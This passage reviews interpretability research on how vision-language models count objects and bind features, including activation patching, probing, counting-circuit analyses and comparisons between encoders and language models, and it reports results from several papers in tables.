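The selection test checks whether each effect is statistically significant. A better test would measure how well number explains a unit's response, compared with size, spacing and perimeter, and would check the unit's preferred number on new images with new kinds of object. If the same images are used to choose the preferred number and to draw the tuning curve, the curve will always peak at that number, even if the peak is partly noise.

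A unit could pass all of these tests and still play no part in counting. To find out, a researcher would have to change the unit's activity. If a unit that prefers four helps the model count, raising its response to an image of five dots should make the model more likely to answer "four", and silencing it should cause errors mainly on images with about four items. Changing other units by the same amount should have neither effect, which would rule out general damage. None of the studies described here ran this test. Mistry and colleagues came closest but measured only overall accuracy.

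Nearly all the evidence also comes from networks unlike the encoders in VLMs, which are usually vision transformers. There seems to be no comparable unit-by-unit analysis of CLIP or another vision transformer. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) instead trained probes on the layers of VLMs, using 10,800 synthetic images that varied number separately from other properties. The probes could decode number from early layers of the vision encoders, and the differences between models arose mainly in the language model. A probe can combine many units, so this result fits a distributed code and a set of number detectors equally well. *NumerosityVLM* acknowledges that its probing evidence is correlational.

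## How vision-language models count, and why they miscount

Number-selective units, if a network has them, respond to a whole set at once. To answer "How many dots are there?", a VLM also has to turn the image into a number word, which takes four steps: picking out each item, avoiding repeats, adding the items up, and naming the total.

A transformer counting in a single pass can count an object more than once because the object covers several tokens, whereas a person might do so by losing their place among the items. The red square fills 36 image tokens in LLaVA-1.5, so a network that simply added up red tokens would get 36 instead of one.

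Accumulating is awkward too, because softmax weights always sum to one. A head that attends equally to all the items copies the average of their values, which is the same for 3 identical items as for 30. The number can still get through if some other token always competes with the items for attention. Suppose, as a made-up example, that this reference token gets the same score as each of the $n$ items. Its weight is then

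$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

This falls from 0.50 to 0.33 when the number of items rises from one to two, but only from 0.100 to 0.091 when it rises from nine to ten. A code like this would make large numbers harder to tell apart than small ones.

### Accuracy on simple images

In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three sets of images showing 1 to 10 items. SynDot shows black dots on white, and SynPoly shows coloured polygons with three to six sides. SynReal shows realistic animals, people and cars made by an image generator, and human checkers verified the counts. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

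| Model | SynDot | SynPoly | SynReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.1% | 53.7% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.2% | 70.3% | 88.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 24.1% | 33.3% | 54.3% |

The Qwen models' dot counts were within one of the correct number more than 95% of the time, compared with only 39% for LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-1.5's difficulty may come partly from where the dots are. Each dot is about 8 pixels wide and lies in the middle of a 28-pixel cell. Qwen2.5-VL encodes that cell as a single image token, but LLaVA-1.5 uses 14-pixel patches, which split the dot among four tokens.

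Accuracy falls quickly above ten. Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 35.0% of images with 11 to 20 dots and 10.4% of those with 21 to 30. Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, went up to 50 objects and measured the average error as a share of the true number. For objects in various colours, the errors were as follows:

| Objects | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-9B | Kimi-VL-A3B |
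|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.081 | 0.044 |
| 10–19 | 0.097 | 0.103 | 0.078 | 0.090 |
| 20–29 | 0.182 | 0.116 | 0.109 | 0.107 |
| 30–39 | 0.223 | 0.144 | 0.150 | 0.172 |
| 40–50 | 0.395 | 0.142 | 0.186 | 0.190 |

An error of 0.142 on 45 objects is about six objects, so even the largest model only estimates at this size.

Counting is much harder for these models when the image also contains objects that should not be counted. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, asked Qwen3-VL-32B to count the black stones on small Go boards that also held white stones. Its accuracy dropped above five stones and was close to zero by 15, although it was prompted to reason step by step. All these figures come from open models, and Sengupta and colleagues caution that larger or proprietary models may fail in different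 ways.

### Tracing the count through Qwen2.5-VL

Che and colleagues used two methods to find out how Qwen2.5-VL-7B counts. The first, Visual Activation Patching, patches activations between two images with the same layout but different numbers of dots, such as three and five. The researchers patch one group of tokens at a time, layer by layer.

On 100 such pairs, patching all the image tokens reliably changed the answer up to about layer 15 of 28, then lost its effect. From layer 15, patching the last token of the prompt changed the answer instead, with the strongest effect at layer 23. Patching the question or the system prompt had almost no effect. The researchers also applied the unembedding matrix to the last token's vector at each layer, a method called the logit lens. The correct number entered the ten highest-scoring tokens between layers 19 and 26 and ranked first in the last two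 layers.

In InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, influence also passed from the image tokens to the last prompt token. In LLaVA-1.5, the image tokens lost their influence but the last prompt token did not gain it. Che and colleagues suspect that training left this route underdeveloped, which would fit the model's low accuracy.

Patching single heads showed which ones matter. Only 43 of the 784 heads changed the answer's logit by more than a small threshold. To interpret them, the researchers built HeadLens, which converts one head's output into scores for words:

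$$\ell_i = U\,T\!\left(\tilde{h}_i W_O\right) + c$$

Here $\tilde{h}_i$ is the output of head $i$, with zeros in place of the other heads' outputs, and $W_O$ is the matrix that maps the heads' outputs into the residual stream. Zeroing the other heads is valid because $W_O$ is linear, so the separate contributions add up to the block's output. $U$ is the unembedding matrix, and $c$ is a constant. $T$ is a correction learned separately for each layer, which is needed because vectors in the middle of the network are not yet in the form needed for $U$.

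An earlier method, AttentionLens, trains a separate translator for each head to reproduce the model's final prediction, which makes heads look informative whether or not they contribute. On average, its top word for a head matched the model's answer 40.5% of the time, compared with 15.7% for HeadLens. HeadLens reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because its corrections are also trained to match the final prediction.

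Che and colleagues sort the heads into four kinds:

| Kind | Layers | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | Mostly layer 1 | Attend to objects; HeadLens gives colours and shapes |
| Cross-modal routing | Mostly 18–24 | Attend to the image and pass information to the text |
| Counting aggregation | Late, especially 26 | Attend mostly to text; HeadLens gives the final number |
| Existence and difficulty awareness | 23 and 26 | One gives "1" if any object is present; one mixes numbers with words such as "difficult" |

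The evidence is strongest for the aggregation heads. The three heads with the largest effects are all in layer 26, and their top HeadLens word is the correct number in 53 to 77% of cases. Two of them still give about 30% of their attention to the image, so they may also do some routing.

The routing heads are less well understood. The paper's main text describes them as producing number words, but its appendix says that they do not directly encode numbers. The strongest head, in layer 18, gives 94% of its attention to the image, but only 13% of that goes to the dots. The correct number is among its top ten words 13% of the time. It may pass on other information that later layers turn into a number.

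The evidence for the other two kinds comes mainly from HeadLens. The 20 heads with the largest effects include neither the existence head nor any head from layer 1. The difficulty head does affect the answer, but the words it produces don't show that the model uses an estimate of difficulty.

### Strengthening the circuit

To test whether these findings are useful, Che and colleagues fine-tuned the three models on 8,000 images of dots and polygons, with at most ten items each. They added a loss term that pushed attention towards the objects' centres in layers with many grounding or routing heads, much as Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's loss did, and also sharpened the attention of the routing and aggregation heads. The table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning. PixMo-Count and CountBenchQA consist of real-world images.

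| Model | SynDot | SynPoly | SynReal | PixMo-Count | CountBenchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.1 → 89.2 | 53.7 → 79.1 | 73.5 → 84.8 | 58.8 → 64.2 | 80.4 → 82.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.2 → 95.4 | 70.3 → 93.4 | 88.8 → 91.2 | 58.8 → 67.0 | 88.0 → 90.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 24.1 → 75.3 | 33.3 → 72.5 | 54.3 → 60.1 | 31.9 → 32.6 | 42.2 → 47.9 |

The paper's headline gain of 8.36 points is Qwen2.5-VL's average improvement on SynReal and PixMo-Count, and it would be about 6.1 with CountBenchQA included. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images, without the attention loss or the sharpening, already gave 6.3 of the 11.4 points on SynReal and 2.9 of the 5.4 on PixMo-Count. The two additions based on knowledge of the circuit therefore account for less than half of the improvement.

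The training also raised Qwen2.5-VL's average on three general benchmarks by 1.54 points. The researchers attribute this to shared circuits, since the critical heads for counting and for reasoning-heavy tasks overlap by more than a third. (They compare the top 20 heads for each task, and an overlap of a third by their measure means 10 heads in common.) When they trained the model to name the colour or shape of a single polygon instead, the average fell by 0.3 points. This control differed from the counting training in other ways, including the number of images and which layers the fine-tuning could change.

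Training Qwen3-VL-8B on counts up to ten improved its accuracy only modestly on larger counts, from 35.0% to 48.2% on 11 to 20 dots and from 10.4% to 18.3% on 21 to 30. Its accuracy on the training range was 95.4%, and a model that had learned a general counting procedure should not do so much worse on larger counts.

### A vision transformer that counts

HeadLens and probes can find a number in vectors that the model never uses. Huang and Chang (2025) studied this problem in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, using a network small enough to test thoroughly. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to classify images by the number of items they contained, from 1 to 10. Each item was a black square filling one patch or a rectangle filling three. The network classified every test image correctly.

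This classifier takes its answer from an extra token, CLS, that collects information from the image patches. The main experiment compared an image of a square and a rectangle with the same image minus the rectangle. The researchers copied the activations of different tokens from one run to the other and trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens.

| Tokens | Where patching changes the answer | Where a probe reads the total |
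|---|---|---|
| The rectangle, or the empty patches in its place | Early layers | Not from early layers |
| The square, present in both images | Middle layers | Weakly in the middle layers, over 90% in the final ones |
| CLS | Final layers only | Over 90% from the middle layers |

The second row is the most surprising. In the middle layers, copying the square's vector from the two-object run made the model answer "two" for an image of one object, even though the square is in both images. By then the vector evidently contained information about the rest of the scene.

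Tests on larger scenes suggest that the copied rectangle carried only a rough or partial total. When the researchers copied the rectangle from an image of three objects into an image of the rectangle alone, the answer rose to two but never to three. With four objects, copying the rectangle and one square briefly produced an answer of three, but copying a second square as well never produced four.

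Huang and Chang offer a tentative account of the mismatch. In the middle layers, CLS already contains a good estimate, but the image patches are still writing to it, so they correct a CLS vector replaced by activation patching. By the final layers, CLS has received the information needed for the answer. The patches still contain the total, but it no longer affects the answer.

The mismatch also comes partly from what the two tests require. A probe has to identify one of ten numbers from a single token, whereas patching only has to switch the answer between "one" and "two", for which a vague signal of "more" is enough. The architecture also matters, because after the last attention step an image patch's vector can't reach CLS and so can't affect this classifier's answer. In LLaVA-1.5 the projector passes on the patch vectors, so the language model could read a total that this classifier can't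 use.

### Listed words and objects in images

Counting words in a list removes the visual part of the problem. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2025) compares counting in text and in images, using lists such as "apple, apple, apple" for Qwen2.5-7B and images of simple shapes for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its tool, CountScope, is a short prompt that contains a placeholder item and asks how many items there are. The researchers copy a token's vector into the placeholder, and the model's answer shows what number the vector encodes.

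In lists of one repeated word, each occurrence encoded its position. The fifth produced "five" with probability 1.00 and the ninth produced "nine" with probability 0.84. In images of five identical shapes, the probability of the matching number was between 0.34 and 0.76. In both models, the numbers one to nine became readable in order, from about layer 5 to layer 16. Hasani and colleagues infer that larger numbers need more layers and that a network's depth limits how far it can count.

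To test whether the model keeps a running counter, they copied the last $k$ items of one list over the first $k$ items of another. A model that continues from the copied items should answer

$$N_{\text{source}} + N_{\text{target}} - k$$

For example, copying the last of five apples over the first of four should give a count of eight. The researchers score each test by averaging the rise in the probability of the predicted answer and the fall in the probability of the original answer. With two copied items, the score was 0.90 for lists that came after the question and 0.16 for lists that came before it. For images, it was about 0.42 in either order. The counter therefore works best when a language model gets the counting question before the list, and the evidence for a counter in images is weaker.

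Models also represent the total in different places for text and images. In a list, the total is mainly at the last word, while in an image the background often carries it more strongly than the objects do. In the largest images, the CountScope probability was 0.61 for the background and 0.42 for the objects, which fits the routing heads' preference for background. Commas in a list also offer a shortcut, because each one after the first carries the next word's number in the list. When the researchers replaced every comma's vector with the first comma's, performance collapsed.

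Hasani and colleagues conclude that counting follows the same general pattern in both kinds of model. Pang and colleagues conclude that a single network uses separate mechanisms to count in text and in images. They trained a small VLM to count up to 99 characters in text but only up to 49 stones in images. It then counted 50 to 99 characters perfectly and 50 to 99 stones with 0% accuracy. In about 74% of cases, the heads it needed for the two tasks did not overlap. These conclusions are compatible because Hasani and colleagues compared two different networks, which can follow similar steps without sharing any components. But the head analysis comes from a two-layer language model. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the evidence for separate mechanisms is that its errors in text were mostly off by one, while its errors on images were widely scattered.

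### Four explanations of miscounting

The main explanations predict different kinds of error:

| Explanation | Errors it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't keep similar items separate | More errors when items look alike, touch or overlap |
| Attention is in the wrong place | Errors that go away when attention moves to the items |
| Prior knowledge overrides the image | Answers that match the usual number of a familiar thing |
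| Few training captions give exact numbers | A sharp drop above the numbers common in training |

**Similar items.** Campbell and colleagues found that commercial models counted identical objects worst. Newer results on open models don't show this pattern. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did much better on identical dots than on varied polygons, and in Sengupta and colleagues' tests its relative error was 0.36 for multicoloured objects and 0.10 for green ones. Neither comparison isolates the effect of similarity. The polygons also differ from the dots in size, and a model may misjudge what counts as a polygon.

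Pang and colleagues argue that the models do keep the items apart. A probe detected whether each image token held a black stone, and the sum of its outputs was nearly the right total even where Qwen3-VL-32B miscounted. However, the researchers did the adding, so this shows that the network separates the stones, not that it represents a total. Each stone on these boards also fills exactly one token, while overlapping objects in a photograph are harder to separate.

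Sengupta and colleagues changed how much attention the language model gives to image tokens. They tested this on synthetic images with textured backgrounds and on photographs from FSC-147, a counting benchmark. The table shows accuracy for some of their methods.

| Change | Qwen3-VL-8B, synthetic | Kimi-VL, synthetic | Qwen3-VL-8B, photographs | Kimi-VL, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 32% | 22% | 16% |
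| Double the weight of the whole image | 7% | 16% | 23% | 20% |
| Halve it | 10% | 20% | 12% | 14% |
| In late layers, double the objects and halve the background | 35% | 30% | 26% | 14% |

The last method needs a separate segmentation model to mark the objects. The paper calls such targeted changes the most robust, but they helped only Qwen here. Judging from the percentages, the sample was probably about 50 photographs, so Qwen's gain on them may be two images.

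Another of their results suggests that attention is not the main cause of miscounting. The models made much larger errors on images with more than 30 objects than on images with fewer than 10, but their attention maps followed similar patterns for both. Emphasising the objects may also remove useful information if, as Hasani and colleagues found, the background encodes much of the total count.

**Prior knowledge.** According to Sengupta and colleagues, Vo and colleagues (2025) found that strong commercial models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fall back on memorised patterns when they count. A model shown a dog with five legs, for instance, might answer "four". This can explain confident errors on familiar things even when the number is small, but not errors on scattered dots, which have no usual number.

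Vision-language models may miscount partly because their training data contains few exact numbers. In 2023, *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* by Paiss and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on extra counting data, an early attempt to make up for the lack of exact numbers in ordinary captions. The gains from fine-tuning on dots and polygons also suggest that lack of practice is part of the problem. The most direct evidence comes from a small VLM whose training data Pang and colleagues controlled. It failed at exactly the first number it had not seen in an image.

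The model's wrong answers clustered at 49, the largest number in its visual training, and at small numbers such as 5 and 6, rather than near the correct number. Sometimes it gave no answer. Yet it could still judge whether an image and a text contained the same number of items, with over 70% accuracy for much of the range from 50 to 99. It represented the quantity to some extent but had not learned to name it. Pang and colleagues conclude that more data alone won't be enough, though their experiment did not test what happens when the visual training covers larger numbers.

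Naming the number also seems to be a weak point in released models. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, studied four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on images of up to nine objects. When a model answered incorrectly, probes often still recovered the correct number (see the next section). The researchers then steered the last token's vector by adding the probe's direction for the correct number and subtracting its direction for the model's wrong one. This raised accuracy, while random directions lowered it. Because the edit is chosen using the correct answer, the result shows that these directions can control the output, but not that the model would find the right number without help.

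A more practical version needs no answer key once the probes are trained. A detector reads the internal vectors, and the model gets a second prompt only when the detector predicts an error. This raised accuracy by up to 15.6 points.

### Going through the items one by one

Writing down each object's coordinates helped Qwen2.5-VL count beyond its training range, but reasoning in words without coordinates helps much less. On images of 10 to 20 objects, Hasani and colleagues measured 10.0% accuracy with a direct answer, 15.3% with step-by-step reasoning, and 50.4% with a direct answer when lines divided the image into four regions.

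With 16 objects, each region would hold four on average, a number that models usually get right. CountScope also found more information about the count in the last three regions with the lines than without them (0.37 against 0.18). The prompt in this experiment mentioned counting before the image, so the task could affect how the model processed the image tokens.

Models trained to reason at length did not do better overall in Sengupta and colleagues' tests. Kimi-VL's reasoning version made larger errors than its ordinary version. Qwen's reasoning version counted well when an image had fewer than ten objects, but with more objects it often got stuck in loops and gave a usable number for only about 13% of images.

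Dividing the image can make the model count an object twice, because a boundary can cut through it. *LVLM-Count* (Qharabagh, Ghofrani and Fountoulakis, 2026) describes a method that splits a counting problem into smaller ones and includes a step to keep the divisions from cutting through objects.

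## Whether information is lost in the vision encoder or ignored by the language model

El-Shangiti and colleagues could often read the correct count from a model's internal vectors even when its answer was wrong. Similar findings for binding and spatial relations raise the question of whether the encoder fails to pass on the right information or the language model receives it and doesn't use it. A better encoder would fix the first problem but do little for the second.

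Information can be lost in the encoder, in the projector, in the language model's layers, or when the model chooses its answer. To find out where, researchers train probes at several of these points and compare the probes' predictions with the model's answers to the same images.

| Result | Likely place of the loss |
|---|---|
| A probe on the encoder's output fails | The encoder, unless the probe is too weak |
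| A probe works on the encoder's output but not after the projector | The projector |
| A probe works on the image tokens but not on the last token of the prompt | The step that moves information from image to text |
| A probe works on the last token, but the answer is wrong | The final layers, or the wording of the question and its options |

*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a design of this kind. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) applies one to diagrams, with separate linear probes for the encoder, the image tokens and the text tokens.

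### Binding information as a formal measure

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define what it means for a representation to contain bindings. They describe a scene with two lists of ones and zeros, a feature code $F$ that records which features occur and an object code $O$ that records which combinations of features occur.

| Scene | $F$: red, blue, square, circle | $O$: red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle |
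|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Blue square, red circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

The binding information in a representation $Z$ is the amount by which $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the object code, in bits:

$$B(Z) = I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

$H(O)$ is the uncertainty about $O$ before seeing $Z$, and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. If the two scenes in the table are equally likely, $H(O)$ is 1 bit. If $Z$ is the sum of the four feature vectors, it is the same for both scenes, so $H(O \mid Z)$ is also 1 bit and $Z$ contains no binding information.

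For a real network, Huang and colleagues estimate $H(O \mid Z)$ by training a probe to predict $O$ from $Z$ and measuring its cross-entropy loss. If a probe always gives the correct scene a probability of 90%, its loss is 0.15 bits and the estimated binding information is 0.85 bits. The loss can't be smaller than the true $H(O \mid Z)$, so a weak probe underestimates the binding information.

A representation could also reduce uncertainty about $O$ just by recording the features. To remove this contribution, Huang and colleagues subtract the feature information:

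$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z)$$

This holds because the object code determines the feature code. The estimate is less reliable than the first because it is the difference between two underestimates, so it could be too high or too low.

The experiment used DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained on images without captions, and scenes of 18 coloured shapes. The object code had 39.9 bits of uncertainty, 7.0 of which concerned only the features. The table compares CLS, the token that summarises the whole image, with the full set of patch vectors.

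| Vectors | Probe | Share of binding information | Share beyond the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | Linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| CLS | Quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| CLS | Four-layer network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patches | Attention, then quadratic | 92.2% | 94.1% |

Knowing every feature but none of the bindings would give 7.0 of 39.9 bits, or 17.5%, so the linear probe recovered almost no bindings from CLS. A quadratic probe, which multiplies pairs of entries, did nearly as well as the much larger network. Most of the recoverable bindings in CLS therefore seem to take the form of products, as in the formula that Uselis and colleagues fitted to their own models.

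VLMs usually receive the patch vectors, so the last row matters most for them. The shapes in these scenes did not overlap, and when an object was present, the probe's attention almost always went to its patch. Much of the 92.2% may therefore reflect only that different objects occupied different patches. The encoder kept the objects apart, but the probe did not have to separate features of different objects at the same location.

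Huang and colleagues also tested rendered images from a low camera angle, where objects hide one another. DINOv2 retained 45.0% of the binding information beyond the features in these images, compared with 58.7% from the highest angle. Raising CLIP's input size from 224 to 336 pixels increased the share it retained from 47.7% to 56.4% on coloured shapes, but only from 45.8% to 46.4% on colours in photographs. These tests used CLS and the average of the patch vectors, so they show how much information is lost in compression into two vectors, not how much a language model could get from all the patches.

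The measure also clarifies the stage-by-stage test. In a model like LLaVA-1.5, each stage computes its vectors from those of the stage before. If the question itself gives nothing away about the scene, then

$$I(O;Z_{\text{encoder}}) \ge I(O;Z_{\text{projector}}) \ge I(O;\text{answer})$$

Probe accuracy doesn't have to fall in the same way, because a later layer can make information easier or harder for a simple probe to extract without changing how much is there.

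### Which patches belong to one object

An object usually covers many patches, and the network has to group them. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether encoders represent this grouping. They call the property IsSameObject, and train a probe to predict it from the vectors $x$ and $y$ of two patches:

$$\text{IsSameObject}(x,y) = \sigma\!\left(x^{\top}W_1^{\top}W_2\,y + b\right)$$

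$W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices that keep only a few directions of each vector, and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. The probe multiplies the two vectors because the answer depends on whether they match, which a linear probe can't detect. As expected, quadratic probes did much better than linear ones on DINOv2-Large.

The images were photographs from ADE20K, a dataset with an outline for every object. Always answering "different" is 72.6% accurate, so the last column shows the share of this baseline's errors that each probe removed.

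| Encoder | Training | Probe accuracy | Baseline errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Matching different views of an image | 90.2% | 64% |
| ViT-L | Classifying photographs | 84.2% | 42% |
| CLIP ViT-L | Matching images with captions | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE ViT-L | Reconstructing hidden patches | 76.3% | 14% |

All four are vision transformers, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the signal. CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, has a much weaker signal than DINOv2.

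The information that separates similar objects also changes with depth in the encoder. Li and colleagues made a test image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In DINOv2, the middle layers grouped patches by individual object, but later layers increasingly grouped all the red cars together. A projector that receives only late-layer features may therefore miss some of this information. This could be one reason why Qi and colleagues got better spatial answers by adding features from LLaVA-1.5's intermediate encoder layers.

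To test whether the signal matters, Li and colleagues took the part of each patch's vector that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of an image, at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. They then retrained a small network to outline individual objects from the altered vectors. The overlap between its outlines and the true ones fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. When they instead gave every patch the average signal of its true object, the overlap rose to 37.0%. This increase is weaker evidence than it seems, because the edit used the true outlines, which the network had to predict. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that binding improves performance.

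Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the same signal weakens with distance. For two patches of one object, $d$ patches apart, the probe's probability of "same" follows

$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

In CLIP, $\lambda$ was about 7.6 patches and $c$ about 0.42. Opposite corners of the red square from the first section are about 7 patches apart, and at that distance the decaying part of the signal would be at 39% of its initial strength. In DINO models, the probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs in objects of 2 to 4 patches, but 61.6% in objects of 64 or more.

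Singal treats $c$ as a second part of the signal, which tracks an object's class and doesn't depend on distance. Judging how much grouping a floor of 0.42 represents would also require the probability that the probe gives to distant patches of different objects. The effect of class is clearer, because the probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, even when Singal matched the pairs for distance or object size. A simple comparison of vector similarity showed a gap of only 5 to 6 points. This weakness in the encoder would make it harder to count similar objects that are close together, though Singal did not test counting.

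### Models that do worse than their own encoders

Researchers suspected the encoder early on. *Vision Language Models Are Blind*, a 2024 paper on simple visual tests, compared the models' vision to that of an intelligent person with myopia. According to TechTalks' *Why vision-language models fail on simple visual tests* (2024), one possible cause is "late fusion", in which the encoder extracts features before the model processes the question. On this account, the encoder may discard a detail because it has no information about which details will matter. Tests of the models' answers alone can't confirm this.

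*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compares VLMs directly with their encoders. Each VLM pairs one of four unmodified encoders with the language model Vicuna. In the matching tasks, one image has a marked point and another has four, labelled A to D. The direct readout from the encoder selects the point whose patch vector is most similar to that of the reference point, and it needs no training. Only the depth task required a trained readout.

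The table shows the accuracy of the readout, the full model, and the full model with a blank image, all using CLIP. The last two columns repeat the comparison for DINOv2.

| Task | CLIP readout | CLIP model | CLIP model, blank image | DINOv2 readout | DINOv2 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching similar object parts | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% | 53.6% | 22.5% |
| Matching points in two views of a scene | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% | 81.9% | 17.0% |
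| Matching parts by function | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% | 41.1% | 15.5% |
| Which object is closer | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 88.7% | 65.3% |
| Matching art styles | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% | 67.5% | 53.0% |
| Finding the image with a different object | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% | 59.8% | 31.5% |

Guessing gives 25% accuracy on the first three tasks and 50% on the next two. The models did little better with the real image than with a blank one, and gave a similar distribution of answers. Across the four encoders, the average drop from readout to model ranged from 15 percentage points for similar object parts to 45 for points in two views. DINOv2 had the best readout on five of the six tasks, but a model using it was not the best on any task.

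The readout's task is easier than the VLM's. The researchers give the readout the positions of the marked points and have it compare their vectors, while the VLM has to find the marks, link them to the letters and compare points in different images. These extra steps could explain some of the gap even if the language model doesn't ignore the features.

Fu and colleagues also tested whether the prompt was the problem by training up to ten extra vectors at its start, using 1,000 examples of each task. This helped only slightly. According to the project page for *Hidden in plain sight*, fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the projector, and also did the most to reduce the models' bias toward certain answer letters. The fine-tuning result is better evidence than probing that the language model is the main limit, because the models answered better with the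 same encoder once the language model had changed.

### Copying out a grid

In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a grid of coloured cells and a number for each colour, and asked for the matching grid of numbers. They trained a small convolutional probe to do the same from the encoder's output. With three colours, guessing gets about 33% of cells right.

Qwen3-VL-8B got 71.2% of cells right on a 4 by 4 grid and 35.0% on a 12 by 12 grid. A probe on its encoder got every cell right on a 32 by 32 grid. Zhang and colleagues call this gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's digital agnosia, after the condition in which people can see something but not recognise it.

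Two commercial models also failed on larger grids. The table gives the share of cells they got right, with the share of completely correct grids in brackets.

| Grid | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 99.9% (97.3%) | 100% (99.0%) |
| 9 × 9 | 65.6% (0%) | 100% (97.3%) |
| 12 × 12 | 41.5% (0%) | 99.2% (69.7%) |
| 20 × 20 | 33.7% (0%) | 87.8% (0%) |
| 32 × 32 | 0% (0%) | 38.5% (0%) |

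GPT-5-mini scored zero on the largest grid, far below chance, so it probably did not produce a usable matrix. Neither model is its developer's strongest.

The probe and the VLM again face different tasks. The probe predicts all the cells at once, while the VLM must write 144 numbers for a 12 by 12 grid and keep its place throughout. In Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, errors generally increased towards the right and bottom of the grid, as expected if the models lose their place. Asking the VLM about single cells would separate this problem from a failure to read colours.

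Comparing model sizes helps to rule out the encoder as the source of the errors. Qwen3-VL's 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions use the same encoder design, and the probe was 72.3% accurate on 48 by 48 grids for both, but the 32-billion version copied grids far better. The two smallest versions use a smaller encoder, and the probe did better on it (81.6%) even though the complete models did worse.

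The encoder does limit accuracy on finer grids. The images are 512 pixels wide and the patches 16 pixels, so a 32 by 32 grid has exactly one cell per patch, the most favourable case. In a 64 by 64 grid, each patch contains four cells, and the probe's accuracy fell to 54.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B's encoder and 69.3% for InternVL3.5-8B's. Cells that crossed patch boundaries were also harder to recover. The errors occurred at the same places in the image whatever the grid size, which suggests that they come from the encoder.

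### Between the encoder and the answer

The projector has received less attention than the encoder or the language model. When Fu and colleagues applied their readouts to the projector's output and to the image tokens in each language-model layer, accuracy mostly stayed close to the encoder's, except in the final layer, where DINOv2's accuracy dropped sharply on two tasks. In these models, the projector and the early layers did not destroy the information the tasks needed.

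There are also theoretical reasons to expect a simple projector to lose little information. A single matrix, as in the original LLaVA, loses information only if it maps different inputs to the same output, which it can avoid if the output vector is at least as long as the input. Projectors that merge patches can lose more because they combine several vectors into one token. In Qwen3-VL-8B, each encoder vector has 1,152 entries, so a block of four has 4,608, and a token with fewer entries can't preserve everything in them.

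Zhang and colleagues placed their probes before this merging step, so their results don't distinguish a failure in the projector from one in the language model. Merging probably doesn't explain the failure on the 12 by 12 grid, though. A block of 2 by 2 patches is 32 pixels wide and each cell is about 43, so no block contains more than four colours, and many contain only one.

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes for the coordinates of objects in charts gave different results in different models. Their accuracy dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision's language model and did not recover, but stayed fairly high in InternVL3's. In LLaMA-3.2, accuracy rose through the language model's layers but did not reach the encoder's level. A drop in accuracy can mean that the model has lost the coordinates, or that it now stores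 them in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Some errors arise after the right information has reached the last token. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models saw images of familiar things with an unusual number of some part and had to count that part. Probes estimated the count from the last prompt token at every layer. When Qwen models gave the familiar number instead, a reliable probe at some middle layer had assigned over 50% probability to the true number in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Later layers favoured the familiar number.

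A case counts if any one of many layers passes the threshold, which makes such cases easier to find. The probe must also be over 90% accurate on other images, which prevents the worst of this effect. For the remaining cases, roughly half in the smaller model, the probes don't show whether the true count ever reached the last token.

### Why studies disagree

Some tasks need only information that fits in one patch, such as the colour of a cell. Others need the encoder to separate similar objects or group distant patches, and Singal found it weaker at these. Alam and colleagues found that the effect of changing the encoder also depended on the task. Replacing CLIP with AIMv2 in LLaVA-1.5 greatly improved counting on CountBenchQA. On MMVP, a benchmark built from pairs of images that CLIP confuses, the original CLIP version scored 57.7%, the AIMv2 version 51.3%, and the SigLIP and SigLIP2 versions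 about 43%. This suggests that CLIP's blind spots are not the main limit on MMVP, although all of these models were weak.

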